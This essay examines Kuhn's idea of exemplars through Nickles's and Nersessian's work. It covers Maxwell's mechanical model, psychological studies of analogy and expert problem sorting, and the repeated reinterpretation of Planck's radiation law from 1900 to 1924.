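Psychologists who study analogy usually give people a case that helps them solve a new problem. In a well-known experiment, people read about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army, and then have to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, objects that in frontier research there is often no such case, so the scientist has to build one.

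In her account, Maxwell built a hybrid model that met requirements from both mechanics and what he knew about electricity and magnetism. He solved problems in the hybrid, carried the answers back to electromagnetism, and revised the hybrid when it failed. Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, traces the first version to continuum mechanics, the study of fluids and elastic solids, and the later changes to the mechanics of machines. Neither field contained the whole arrangement of elastic whirlpools and idle wheels.

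The contrast with case-based reasoning is less sharp than this makes it sound. Maxwell did retrieve solved problems, such as the idle wheel and the formula for waves in a solid, and he applied the formula much as a student applies the spring to a block of wood. But he couldn't retrieve a plan for combining these solutions.

Some readers doubt that the mechanical model contributed anything substantial to Maxwell's reasoning. Nersessian, in *Maxwell and "the Method of Physical Analogy"*, recalls her surprise at how many commentators had dismissed his analogies as "merely suggestive". Maxwell's own remarks give them some support. He had earlier presented physical analogy as an aid to forming clear ideas, and he called the model's rolling particles provisional and didn't claim that they exist in nature. Morrison (2014), in *How fictional models shape science*, calls the medium "a piece of pure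 fiction". Longair (2015), in *'…a paper …I hold to be great guns'*, a commentary on Maxwell's 1865 paper on the field, explains that the 1865 paper did without the mechanical analogies altogether.

Nersessian replies that Maxwell could derive the equations without the mechanical model only because building it had taught him which general relations between energy of motion and stored energy to keep. In Maxwell's *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), a wave is still a continual exchange between energy of motion and "elastic resilience", though the medium no longer needs rolling parts. The order of the papers supports her, since the displacement current first appears in the earlier paper, which uses the elastic vortices. This is good evidence of how Maxwell reached the equations, but weaker evidence that he needed the vortices, because we can't test whether he would have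 succeeded without them.

### Giere's families of models

Ronald Giere's view of a theory as a family of idealised models explains how Maxwell could use a machine he didn't believe in. The simple harmonic oscillator belongs to one such family. Adding a drag force proportional to speed makes it a damped oscillator, and adding a regular push as well makes it a driven one. Giere calls the further claim that a real system comes close to one of these models a theoretical hypothesis, and only that claim can be right or wrong about the world. If a pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, its period is only 0.2 per cent longer than the simple oscillator's. At 60 degrees it is 7 per cent longer, and the hypothesis that the pendulum is close to a simple oscillator is much less useful.

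Such a hypothesis can be limited to certain respects. Someone who treats a spring as a harmonic oscillator, for example, ignores its width and the number of its coils. Nersessian thinks Maxwell intended his drawing similarly, as a picture of how the parts of any suitable system would have to be related. On this reading, Maxwell claimed that the electromagnetic field resembles the machine in its stresses and energy, and he could later discard the wheels without giving up the claim.

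### Running a model in the head

A mental model exists in one person's head, unlike Giere's models, which are abstract structures that anyone can write down. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people often reason by experimenting on internal models instead of applying logic to sentences. For example, someone who has to get an armchair through a doorway imagines turning it. The imagined chair keeps its shape and can't pass through the solid door frame, although the person never states these facts as rules.

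Psychologists have found some support for this. When people imagine moving between objects separated by a wall, the time they take fits a route around the wall rather than through it. In another experiment, people thought of electricity either as flowing water or as a crowd of moving objects, and researchers could trace particular inferences, including mistaken ones, to the analogy each person had used. Nersessian needs to assume only that for some problems people build a temporary model of the situation and manipulate it, and she leaves open whether that model resembles a picture.

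Nickles adds that infants and animals may reason with such models without language, but that scientists need symbols when they use a model to calculate. Maxwell needed both imagination and symbols, since a reader can imagine the induced current starting and stopping but has to calculate to get the figure of 310,740,000. Maxwell's drawing and instructions show what he wanted readers to imagine, but it is only a plausible guess that he had reasoned the same way beforehand. Nersessian herself observes that scientists seldom report the revisions they make to a thought experiment before publishing it.

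### Cases and models in Nickles's account

Nickles keeps both cases and models in his account. He treats cases as models in Giere's sense, and mental models as their internal counterparts. He points out that Kuhn's exemplars were originally public achievements in the history of science, and that the idealised textbook versions may count as exemplars too. A community uses these public exemplars to give its students mental models, which Nickles expects to vary from one student to another. For example, two physicists may picture the same textbook pendulum differently.

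Nickles concedes that this takes "a little stretching", since Giere's models come without problems or solutions. A student can't learn from the equation of a harmonic oscillator which questions are worth asking about it or what a good answer looks like, and Nickles relies on exemplars to teach both in his reply to the *Meno*. He also admits that researchers on case-based reasoning have been more disciplined, because they had to make their programs run. Work on mental models is more flexible, but much of it doesn't yet address how a computer could reason this way.

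Nersessian is less conciliatory. In a note to her chapter in the Cambridge volume, she writes that cases are often too specific to transfer unless the new problem is very close to the old one. A model leaves more unspecified, so a reasoner can adapt it more freely.

In *The Role of Generic Models in Conceptual Change*, Griffith, Nersessian and Goel (1996) tried to combine the approaches in a program. They started from a recording of a computer scientist thinking aloud about whether a spring would stretch further if its coils were twice as wide. (It would, by a factor of about eight.) He imagined unwinding the spring into a rod. A wider spring makes a longer rod, which bends further, so he got the right answer. But he was bothered that a bent rod gets steeper along its length, while a stretched spring has the same slope everywhere. He then imagined the coil as a hexagon and saw that pulling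 on one side would twist the next. Twisting, which his original idea of a spring had left out, explained the even slope.

Griffith and colleagues were building a program to reproduce this reasoning. They borrowed from an earlier system by Ashok Goel that stores models of known devices, with their parts, behaviour and functions, and adapts them to design new ones. Each stored item is both a case and a model, the combination Nickles proposes. The recording supports their account of the spring less strongly, because they had to fill in some of the steps between the hexagon and the round coil.

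For normal science, one account can cover both cases and models, provided that the stored model comes with a problem and a solution. Models also help with revision, the step that gave case-based programs the most trouble. Running a model can show what has to change, as when Maxwell's vortices jammed. Similarly, a simulation of CHEF's recipe showed that the broccoli would be soggy. But CHEF's programmer had supplied its repair strategies, and neither Nersessian nor Nickles explains how someone faced with jammed vortices comes to think of gears.

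Maxwell's paper is also an odd example for an account of normal science. Nersessian studies it because it changed the concepts of physics, and Nickles expects the difference between cases and models to be small in ordinary research. The paper bears more directly on Nickles's question of where a field's first exemplars come from. He answers that new traditions can arise when old ones cross, and a reader can follow such a crossing part by part in Maxwell's model, from fluids to gears to elastic solids.

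## What students and scientists do with remembered examples

No one can now find out which solved problems Maxwell had in mind in 1861, but psychologists can test whether living people use the ones they have seen. They give someone a solved problem, then a new one that the same idea would solve, and see whether she uses that idea. These experiments bear on a question that Nickles raises against Kuhn.

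Kuhn thought that students and researchers both solve problems by modelling them on exemplars, and apparently on the same exemplars. Nickles finds this hard to believe. A struggling student may well rely on the pendulum problem worked out in class, but a sixty-year-old physicist probably doesn't keep that example in mind. Once working through exemplars has given people a sense of which problems are alike, the exemplars seem to have served their purpose, and Nickles asks whether an expert needs both the exemplars and that sense of similarity.

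Experts may keep their cases and go on consulting them, or they may have condensed many cases into a few schemas and forgotten the details. The philosopher Joseph Rouse and the sociologist Barry Barnes instead read Kuhn as saying that training mainly gives people skills and a share in a community's way of working, and they think it is a mistake to look for stored cases in individual heads.

### The general and the tumor

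Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) reports the experiments with the general's fortress and the patient's tumor. In the fortress story, mines on the roads will blow up a large force but not a small one, so the general sends small groups down different roads to meet at the fortress. A doctor can treat the tumor in a similar way, by aiming several weak rays, each harmless to healthy tissue, from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

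In one experiment, students worked alone from written booklets. Of the 50 who read no story, 8 per cent found at least part of this solution. Of the 47 who read about the fortress, and whose instructions said the story might contain hints, 76 per cent did. Another 45 read about a general who splits up his army in the same way, but to put on a parade that will impress a dictator, and 49 per cent of them succeeded. Both stories contain the same solution, so the general's goal must have made the difference. This gives Kuhn some support, because his exemplars are problems together with their solutions.

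The hint mattered a great deal. In another experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, and then tried to solve the tumor problem. Of the 12 told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that just one of the three had used the fortress story. The two groups remembered that story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements.

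The last experiment comes close to reproducing the puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. Twenty people spent ten minutes on the tumor problem, memorised the fortress story, then returned to the tumor. Two had solved it before they saw the story. Seven more solved it afterwards without a hint, six needed the hint, and five never solved it. So 11 of the 18 who were still stuck had just memorised a story containing the answer, minutes after looking for it, and failed to recognise it without a hint. The story did help, since none of the ten people who memorised an unrelated one made any progress. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison between people with and without a hint, and the hint again made a significant difference. A gap of six minutes and a change of setting between story and problem can be enough to remove the benefit.

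A person can therefore remember a case well and still get no use from it. Beginners, at least, also need some sense of which problems the case resembles. This would hardly have surprised Kuhn, since these students had spent a few minutes with one story and the students he wrote about had spent years on problem sets. But it should make physics teachers a little uneasy. When a problem comes at the end of a chapter, students can assume that the chapter's worked examples apply, so solving it there doesn't show that they would recognise it elsewhere.

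### Reminded by the surface

According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), novices in statistics, programming and word processing often use earlier examples as guides without prompting, but they do so much less when the examples come from a different field and look dissimilar, as the fortress and the tumor do. Much of the evidence on novices comes from the psychologist Brian Ross, who taught people text-editing commands or probability formulas with examples that had distinctive content. When a later problem had similar content, it reminded them of the earlier example, and they tended to reuse its method even if the problem called for a different one.

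This can continue even after people understand the principle. In the first experiment of the thesis *Abstract knowledge and reliance on similarity in statistical problem solving*, half the subjects received training that gave them an abstract understanding of elementary probability, and the experimenter checked that they had it. Some test problems had a story like that of a training problem that used a related but different principle. Subjects who understood the right principle were still more likely to choose a wrong procedure on these problems than on ones with an unfamiliar story.

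This is the best evidence here that people remember the cases themselves. Someone who remembered only the principle behind the training problems would have no reason to pay attention to what the stories were about. The finding also counts against the view that examples only provide practice in applying rules. But the subjects had seen their examples in the same experiment, so it doesn't show that anyone remembers them for years.

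People don't choose well among remembered examples, either. *Selecting analogous problems* describes experiments in which students picked a worked problem to help them solve a test problem. They did better with examples that contained more of the solution, but they chose by how similar the problems seemed, like a simple case-based program that retrieves the nearest match even if another would be easier to adapt. Mathematics majors were better at picking examples with the same structure as the test problem, but no better at picking ones that contained more than the test problem required.

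Surface similarity misleads experts less easily than novices. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on the underlying physics, but surface similarity still made their judgements clearly worse. This may be because they still remember particular ramps and pulleys, or because they have learned general facts about pulleys, which would produce the same interference without any stored cases.

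### Sorting physics problems

The most cited experiment on how experts see problems is closer to Kuhn's own examples. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, typed 24 problems from a mechanics textbook onto cards. Eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics and eight doctoral students in physics sorted the cards by how they would solve the problems. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't solve them.

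The novices and the doctoral students both sorted the problems into between eight and nine piles on average. Novices put problems about blocks on inclined planes in one pile and problems about rotating discs in another. The doctoral students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same principle, such as the conservation of energy. In a second set of problems, which varied the objects and the physical laws independently, one novice made a pile called "Conservation of Energy" out of two problems that mentioned energy but needed the conservation of momentum to solve.

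The doctoral students were also slower, taking about 45 seconds per card, compared with 30 for the novices. This seems to conflict with the idea that an expert sees a likeness at a glance. Chi and colleagues suggest that the experts had to analyze each problem further to find the principle behind it. When the subjects sorted the same cards again, both groups needed only about 12 seconds per card.

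The researchers also asked two physicists and two novices to think aloud. In one problem, a block of mass M falls from a height X onto a spring of stiffness k, and the solver must find the spring's greatest compression, c. One physicist picked out two moments, before the fall and at the lowest point, and equated the energy lost in falling with the energy stored in the spring, so that Mg(X + c) = ½kc². A novice noticed that falling involves gravity, so F = Mg, and that springs obey F = kc (ignoring the sign), and set the two forces equal. That gives the compression at which the block would eventually come to rest. For a one-kilogram block dropped from half a metre above a spring of stiffness 1,000 newtons per metre, the novice's method gives about 1 centimetre and the physicist's about 11.

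The novice knew both formulas and made no mistakes in the algebra. Like Kuhn's students who understood the chapter but couldn't do the problems, he didn't know what kind of problem he had. The wording of the problem doesn't include "before and after", which is the sort of feature the physicists mentioned and the novices almost never did.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing such a clean split. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, gave 25 problems to just over 400 introductory students, 21 graduate students and 7 professors. They could use only seven of Chi's original problems, because Chi's team had discarded the others. None of Chi's eight novices had made a pile for Newton's second law or for energy principles. On those seven problems, in a class of 109 students whose course didn't use calculus, 18 per cent made a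 pile for Newton's second law and 31 per cent made one for energy principles. Half of Chi's novices had made a pile for inclined planes, but only 19 per cent of this class did. Many students in the calculus-based course sorted as well as some of the graduate students.

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, describe an earlier attempt by Veldhuis to repeat Chi's study. He could draw no conclusion from two sets of ordinary textbook problems, and got the expected result from professors only with sets in which he had deliberately crossed surface features with principles. In their own experiment, with 18 professors and 23 students, most of the variation came from whether a person tended to stack problems together or spread them out, not from expertise. They add, from an informal survey of colleagues, that attempts to repeat Chi's study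 usually fail and that researchers don't publish the failures.

So training probably changes which problems look alike, but less sharply and less predictably than textbooks on expertise suggest. Mason and Singh also found a large difference between professors and the graduate students whom Chi had counted as experts. Nickles sees graduate students as moving from textbook exemplars to research exemplars, so they are a poor test of what experienced scientists have in their heads.

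The way someone sorts problems can't show how they judged which ones were alike. A physicist might compare each card with problems she remembers, or she might use a trained sense of likeness without remembering any. According to *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), the language model GPT-5 sorted 60 exam questions in a way that wasn't novice-like, and such a model has no file of solved problems to consult.

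### Turning cases into schemas

Chi and colleagues explained their results with schemas. A schema for visits to the dentist has slots for the dentist, the chair and the bill. People fill some slots by default, so they assume that the surgery has a ceiling without having to notice it. A schema for a type of physics problem would similarly have slots for the quantities involved, and would include methods for solving such problems.

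To see what such schemas contain, the researchers gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about "inclined plane" problems. One novice talked about the angle, the mass of the block, friction and a possible pulley, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert started with Newton's laws and conservation of energy and explained when each applies, before listing much the same surface features as the novice.

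Nickles reads the early Kuhn as anticipating schema theory, and is tempted to regard the acquired similarity relation as a set of schemas for a mature field. A schema makes some features of a new problem stand out, which is what Kuhn said training does. It also takes up far less memory than a library of cases. Chi's physicists usually named a principle before they had finished reading a problem, and one of them did so after about a fifth of it. Schemas could explain this speed if they start filling their slots at the first phrase.

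Experiments also show schemas forming out of cases. In further work on the tumor problem, Gick and Holyoak (1983) added a statement of the general principle, or a diagram, to a single story. Neither helped much. When people instead read two analogous stories and described what the stories had in common, many worked out the principle, and those who gave better descriptions were more likely to solve the problem. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call this kind of comparison the best-established way to get people to apply a structure to new problems. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) also found that novice negotiators who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two cases separately.

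Using a case can have a similar effect. *Generalizing From the Use of Earlier Examples in Problem Solving* reports experiments by Ross and Kennedy in which people studied four principles of probability and then tried two problems on each. For half the principles, a cue on the first problem pointed to the relevant example. Nobody received a cue on the second problem, but people did better on the principles that had been cued on the first. Working from one example had apparently taught them something about the whole type of problem. On this evidence, cases and schemas look more like earlier and later stages of learning than like rivals.

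The failure of the stated principle favours Kuhn, but schemas bring back the dispute about rules. Chi and colleagues found it easy to rewrite their interviews as lists of instructions of the form "if the problem has this feature, do that". The experts' lists even included the conditions under which each law applies, which Kuhn thought scientists could rarely state. A Kuhnian could reply that a person has to learn from examples to recognise the situations these conditions mention, such as "before and after" situations. Nickles replies differently in Chen, Barker and colleagues' *Kuhn, Cognitive Science, and Conceptual Change*, the abstract of a 1998 symposium in which he took part. He argues that a schema doesn't need rules, because a network of simple connected units could behave as if it had a schema.

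It may be impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether people store cases or schemas. In 2000 Nickles cited a chapter by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou on the "indistinguishability" of the two. Suppose one physicist has averaged a hundred pendulum problems into a summary, while another remembers all hundred and averages them whenever she meets a new one. They will give the same answers. The thesis on probability partly gets around this problem, because it showed people using a detail that a good summary would have left out. But a schema could keep a few such details, and then the two explanations would again predict the same behaviour.

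### Skill and shared practice

Rouse disagrees with the starting point of both explanations. He thinks a scientist who accepts a paradigm has mainly learned how to do things, such as set up an apparatus, judge when to distrust a reading and choose problems worth her time, rather than acquired beliefs or memories. Nickles often prefers this interpretation of Kuhn. Bird holds a related view, that exemplars train habits of thought, but he locates the habits in individuals.

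Barnes gives the community a larger role. An exemplar doesn't determine which new problems it applies to, so scientists have to decide, case by case, whether to treat a new problem as the same as an old one. Their decisions agree because they trained together and continue to correct each other. If they stopped correcting each other, their decisions would drift apart. On this view, the community maintains what Kuhn called an acquired similarity relation, and no individual remembers all of it.

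Some details of the sorting studies fit this well. Several of Chi's problems could be solved with either forces or energy, and the researchers classified them by the solution that their consultant, an engineering student, found simplest or most elegant. Mason and Singh asked several professors whether elegance should count, and the professors disagreed. Wolf and colleagues report that when Singh and another colleague tried the same kind of task with quantum mechanics, the professors who graded the groupings sometimes preferred someone else's to their own. This should not happen if the "deep structure" of a problem is simply there for experts to see.

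But an account of shared practice explains little about a person working alone. It doesn't predict that a familiar story will lead someone to a procedure that she has good reason to reject and that no community would endorse. Nor does it predict that six people will solve the tumor problem as soon as someone tells them to think of a story they already know. Those results depend on what individuals remember and how they search their memories. Rouse and Barnes could answer that these experiments removed everything that makes science a practice. The subjects had no colleagues, apparatus or stake in the answer, and they worked for about an hour on problems that others had already solved.

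### At the frontier

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the meetings of several molecular biology laboratories and recorded what the scientists said. They constantly used analogies, without hints from anyone, to try to explain odd results and plan their next experiments. They took nearly all of these analogies from closely related work, such as an experiment on a similar gene or organism, and very few from outside biology. Bird cites Dunbar's research as part of the evidence that analogical reasoning is used throughout science.

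This is compatible with the tumor experiments, in which most people missed the analogy. Those experiments were an unusually hard test because the fortress and tumor problems look so different. Within a specialty, problems that look alike often do have similar solutions, so an example remembered for its surface resemblance is usually useful. Kuhn expected scientists doing normal science to stay close to problems their field had already solved, and Dunbar's biologists did.

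Nickles expected experts at the frontier to use advanced exemplars from the technical literature, or results they happened to notice, rather than the examples from their own training. The biologists' analogies were of this kind, but they are only evidence of what people say in meetings. A scientist may mention a colleague's experiment to explain an idea she got some other way, and nobody would bother to mention a textbook technique that everyone in the room had used for twenty years.

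Experts may not remember even the research literature very accurately. Kim Vicente and William Brewer (1993) studied how psychologists describe a classic of their own field, Adriaan de Groot's work on chess. De Groot had found that masters could reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look, while weaker players could not. Later authors often credited him with also showing that the masters' advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random, which other researchers established. Because that finding completes the argument, readers who know the theory will easily suppose it was in the original, much as someone remembering a dentist's surgery will fill in the ceiling.

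Nickles thinks this confirms that scientists unconsciously revise past findings to fit their current views, as textbooks do on a larger scale. It is strong evidence against a case library whose records never change, but weaker evidence against the idea that scientists keep cases of some sort, since the psychologists did remember a particular man's study and used it to make a point. Some of them may also have copied the mistake from each other without relying on memory.

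If experts use different cases from students, Nickles's worry about redundancy is much less serious. A scientist may retain the pendulum and the spring only as a schema or a skill, while she still remembers last month's experiment on a related gene as a case, with its details more or less intact. Her old training would then let her see that the recent case is relevant, so she would need both. None of the experiments tests this directly. A direct test would require following the same people from their first textbook into their own research and checking which examples they could still use after forgetting the details.

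## Planck's radiation law: a solved problem that changed as it was reused

Physics textbooks usually credit Max Planck with discovering, in 1900, that energy comes in separate portions, or quanta. In a 1978 book, Kuhn argued that Planck had not meant this. If Kuhn was right, physicists have misremembered a classic of their field, much as the psychologists in Vicente and Brewer's study misremembered de Groot's work on chess.

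Planck's law is Nickles's main historical example because physicists changed this exemplar as they used it. In Kuhn's chain from Galileo to Bernoulli, each step applies an old solution to a new problem. With Planck's law, physicists returned to the same solution for a quarter of a century and kept finding different things in it.

### A formula and a way of counting

A black body is an idealised object that absorbs all the radiation falling on it. Gustav Kirchhoff argued in 1859 that the radiation it gives off depends only on its temperature, whatever its shape or material. Physicists therefore expected to find a single formula for how the energy is spread over frequencies. Wilhelm Wien proposed one in the 1890s. It fitted the measurements until about the end of 1899, when new measurements at low frequencies disagreed with it.

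Planck proposed a replacement in October 1900. In modern notation it is

u = (8πν²/c³) × hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here u is the energy per unit of volume and frequency, ν is the frequency, T is the temperature and c is the speed of light. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy, and h is the new quantity that physicists now call Planck's constant. The formula fitted the data, but Passon and Grebe-Ellis (2017), in *Planck's radiation law, the light quantum, and the prehistory of indistinguishability*, describe it as "only an educated guess" at this stage. Planck wanted to derive it from physical principles and presented a derivation that December.

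Planck pictured the black body as a large number of tiny charged oscillators, which he called resonators. He already had an equation from electrodynamics, u = (8πν²/c³)E, that links the radiation to a resonator's average energy, E. To find E, he used as his exemplar a calculation that Ludwig Boltzmann had published in 1877. Following Boltzmann, he counted the ways of sharing out the total energy among the resonators.

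There are infinitely many ways to share out something that can be divided without limit, so Planck divided the energy into P equal elements of size ε. The number of ways to share P elements among N resonators is (P + N − 1)!/(P!(N − 1)!). For three elements and two resonators this is 4!/(3! × 1!) = 4, since the first resonator can have three, two, one or none. Boltzmann had let his elements shrink to zero size at the end of the calculation. Planck couldn't do this, because his formula came out right only if ε equaled hν.

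### What was an energy element?

Saying that a resonator has two elements could mean that its energy is exactly 2hν and that no resonator can have an energy between 2hν and 3hν. It could also mean that its energy lies somewhere in that range, as a person who is two years old may be two and a half. On either reading, three elements can be distributed between two resonators in four ways. Passon and Grebe-Ellis think that the historians' dispute about Planck comes largely from this ambiguity, which was already present in Boltzmann's paper.

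Martin Klein, the leading historian of quantum theory before Kuhn, had argued in the early 1960s that the formula forced Planck to accept the first meaning. Kuhn replied that "the concept of restricted resonator energy played no role in his thought". He meant that Planck hadn't thought of restricting the energies at all, not that Planck thought of quanta as a mathematical trick. One piece of evidence is that Planck wrote that if dividing the total energy by ε didn't give a whole number, one should take a whole number nearby. This would be an odd remark if energy came only in whole elements, although Planck never repeated it. Defenders of the older view quote his statement that the elements were the most essential point of the calculation, but their size would be just as essential if they were only ranges.

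The dispute badly damaged a friendship of about twenty years. Van Dongen (2020), in *In Europe*, traces it through Kuhn's and Klein's letters and Klein's hostile review of Kuhn's book. In 1906 Planck was lecturing in terms of continuous energies, and Kuhn thought Klein's account required Planck to have reversed his position awkwardly. Klein answered that Planck had studied more of Boltzmann's work in the meantime and had wavered between the two views. He also objected to Kuhn's statement that Planck's formulas and sentences "need not be read literally".

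Kuhn thought he and Klein disagreed about how to do history. He accused Klein of calling Planck and Boltzmann confused when only Klein's interpretation was confused. He told his beginning students to look for passages that make no sense, and then find a reading on which a very intelligent person could have written them. This method had worked for Kuhn with Aristotle, but it makes a historian likely to find a consistent view even where the author didn't have one. Buchwald (2016), in *Thomas Kuhn*, recalls that Kuhn, his former teacher, felt a need, "even compulsion", to find the single core of meaning behind a set of texts.

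Planck may not have made up his mind in 1900. According to van Dongen, most specialists now find Kuhn's account more convincing. *Between classical and quantum* is a little more cautious and describes Planck as at best agnostic. It adds that in his 1920 Nobel lecture, Planck credited Albert Einstein with the correct interpretation of the quanta.

Nickles's argument doesn't depend on Kuhn being right about all of this. If Planck did accept quanta in 1900, Einstein didn't misread him, and the story loses its most surprising step. But physicists still reworked the law later.

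### Einstein and Ehrenfest read the law differently

According to Nickles, the misreading began in 1905, when Einstein and the physicist Paul Ehrenfest took Planck to be addressing a problem of their own, the "ultraviolet catastrophe". Classical physics, applied consistently, implies that the radiation in a closed box has infinite energy, because the energy keeps increasing with frequency.

Einstein's 1905 paper on light, however, started from Wien's older formula, which still works at high frequencies, and didn't depend on Planck's law. Einstein calculated the chance that radiation with frequency ν and total energy E, in a box of volume V₀, would all be in a smaller part of the box with volume V, and got (V/V₀)^(E/hν). For P separate gas molecules the chance is (V/V₀)^P, so three molecules will all be in the left half of the box one eighth of the time. High-frequency radiation therefore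 behaves as if it consisted of E/hν independent particles, which Einstein called light quanta.

Einstein took up Planck's derivation in 1906 and found a contradiction in it. The equation linking the radiation to the resonators assumed that a resonator's energy can vary continuously, but Planck's counting, as Einstein understood it, allowed only whole energy elements. Einstein concluded that the derivation needed a further assumption, that the radiation itself is discrete, and he credited Planck with having introduced light quanta into physics. Planck rejected light quanta, and *I didn't reflect much on what I was doing* notes that nearly all physicists of the time agreed with him. Kuhn later used the same equation as evidence that Planck had never restricted the resonators' energies, in which case he hadn't contradicted himself.

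After 1906, a reader of Einstein could take Planck's law to show that classical physics was wrong about radiation. Ehrenfest's detailed analysis of the formula led him to his "adiabatic principle", which made the law a guide for treating other systems.

If someone slowly shortens the string of a swinging pendulum to a quarter of its length, the frequency and the energy of the swing both double, so the energy divided by the frequency stays the same. The quantum condition allows an oscillator of frequency ν only the energies nhν, where n is a whole number, so it restricts this ratio to nh. A slow change therefore never takes an oscillator from a permitted energy to a forbidden one. Ehrenfest's principle extends this to cases where one kind of system slowly turns into another, so that the permitted states of the first become permitted states of the second. Physicists could then work out quantum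 conditions for systems that Planck had never considered.

### Particles and waves in one formula

In 1909 Einstein used Planck's full law to study how the energy of radiation fluctuates. The energy in a small part of a box varies from moment to moment, even when the temperature is steady. For a volume V and a narrow band of frequencies dν, the average square of the fluctuation is

(hνu + c³u²/8πν²) V dν

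The first term describes particle-like behavior, which *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* compares to the way the number of molecules in a small volume of gas keeps changing. The second term is wave-like and, as *Einstein's contributions to quantum theory* explains, comes from waves interfering, which makes the radiation stronger in some places and weaker in others.

Wien's formula would have given only the particle term, and classical wave theory only the wave term. Their relative size depends on frequency and temperature. The particle term is about 140 times larger for green light at the temperature of the sun's surface, while the wave term is about 6,000 times larger for one-gigahertz radio waves at room temperature. Einstein concluded that a satisfactory theory of light would have to combine particles and waves, so Planck's law now counted against both existing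 pictures of light.

Nobody had such a theory until 1925, when Pascual Jordan applied the new quantum mechanics to a vibrating string and derived a formula of the same form. Werner Heisenberg and others later criticised the derivation, but *Pascual Jordan's resolution of the conundrum of the wave-particle duality of light* (2007) finds it basically sound.

Planck also revised his own solution. In 1911 he proposed that resonators emit energy in quanta but absorb it continuously. A resonator's energy could then lie between whole multiples of hν, which raised its average energy by hν/2, even at absolute zero. Physicists dropped the proposal, but in modern quantum mechanics an oscillator still has this extra energy.

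### Deriving the law again

Planck's derivation depended on resonators that nobody thought were realistic. In 1910 Peter Debye derived the law without them by applying quanta directly to the vibrations of the radiation in the box. The law could now be read as a result about radiation itself.

In 1916, Einstein derived the law in a new way, using atoms with two energy levels that differ by hν. Let n₁ atoms be in the lower level and n₂ in the upper, and let u be the energy density of the radiation at frequency ν. The lower atoms absorb radiation at a rate Bun₁. The upper atoms emit it at a rate n₂(A + Bu), where A represents spontaneous emission and Bu represents emission stimulated by the radiation. In equilibrium the two rates are equal and n₁/n₂ = e^(hν/kT), so u = (A/B)/(e^(hν/kT) − 1). This is Planck's law if A/B is 8πhν³/c³. Without stimulated emission, the −1 disappears, leaving Wien's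 formula. Planck's law had become evidence that light can make an atom emit more light, which is how a laser works.

Planck's way of counting still needed an explanation. Ehrenfest and Heike Kamerlingh Onnes showed in 1914 that it didn't fit Einstein's light quanta of 1905. Three independent quanta can occupy two cells in 2³ = 8 ways, because each can go into either cell. Planck's formula gives four, because it counts only how many elements are in each cell. Ehrenfest and Kamerlingh Onnes concluded that independent quanta lead only to Wien's formula, and that Planck's energy elements were a formal device.

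In 1924 the Indian physicist Satyendra Nath Bose derived Planck's law from light quanta. He counted arrangements that differ only by an exchange of quanta as one. This way of counting had been evidence against light quanta, but it now showed what kind of particles they had to be. Einstein immediately applied Bose's method to a gas of atoms. Nickles describes this as a step towards the idea that matter also behaves like waves, and towards Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics.

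### Adjusting the exemplar as well as the problem

Nickles calls research of this kind "multipass". Scientists return to an important result repeatedly, each time giving it more theoretical or experimental content. They have to, because even the purely logical consequences of a result are seldom obvious. Nobody could have seen stimulated emission in Planck's formula in 1900, although the formula already contained the −1. Each step was fairly conventional, but the sequence looks like a revolution to people who treat two or three decades as one event.

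Nickles also argues that a scientist can fit a problem to an exemplar either by reshaping the problem until it resembles the exemplar or by reinterpreting the exemplar to suit the problem. Planck reinterpreted Boltzmann's method, for example. He needed a finite count for radiation, so he kept the energy elements that Boltzmann had removed at the end. The case-based cycle has no step for changing what an old case means.

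Nickles thinks normal science would have looked less rigid in *Structure* if Kuhn had discussed such reworking as fully there as in his book on Planck. But it isn't obvious that physicists were reworking a single exemplar, and Nickles puts the word "single" in quotation marks. Einstein's derivation from atoms doesn't involve counting elements, and it shares little with Planck's beyond the problem and the answer.

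### The version in the textbooks

Students rarely see Planck's original solution. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote in his textbook that Planck's derivation was "lengthy and not worth repeating here". Many textbooks also present the law as a response to the ultraviolet catastrophe, which Ehrenfest named only in 1911. Klein, on whom Passon and Grebe-Ellis rely, found no sign that physicists in 1900 were aware of such a crisis. Textbooks commonly say that Einstein adopted Planck's quanta in 1905, and many treat his independent light quanta as if they were modern photons.

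Nickles expects solved problems to change as they are reused. Textbook exemplars are idealised versions written later, with most of the context removed, and working scientists read old results in light of their current problems. When Kuhn and his collaborators interviewed the founders of quantum physics, they found that even Niels Bohr couldn't correctly recall his own early problems. Nickles therefore distinguishes the exemplars historians study from those a scientific community actually uses.

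The cleaned-up textbook version does less harm in physics than one might expect, because a student can use a modern derivation without knowing what Planck intended. But it hides how much the exemplar has changed. A reader who knows only the textbook will think physicists have applied one fixed solution since 1900, and Kuhn's account of exemplars gives a similar impression.

### A dilemma for Kuhn

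In "Some Puzzles about Kuhn's Exemplars" (2012), Nickles made this into a dilemma, which Sankey sets out in his review. Either exemplars are fixed and scientists can't modify them during normal science, or scientists can modify them and the distinction between normal science and revolution blurs.

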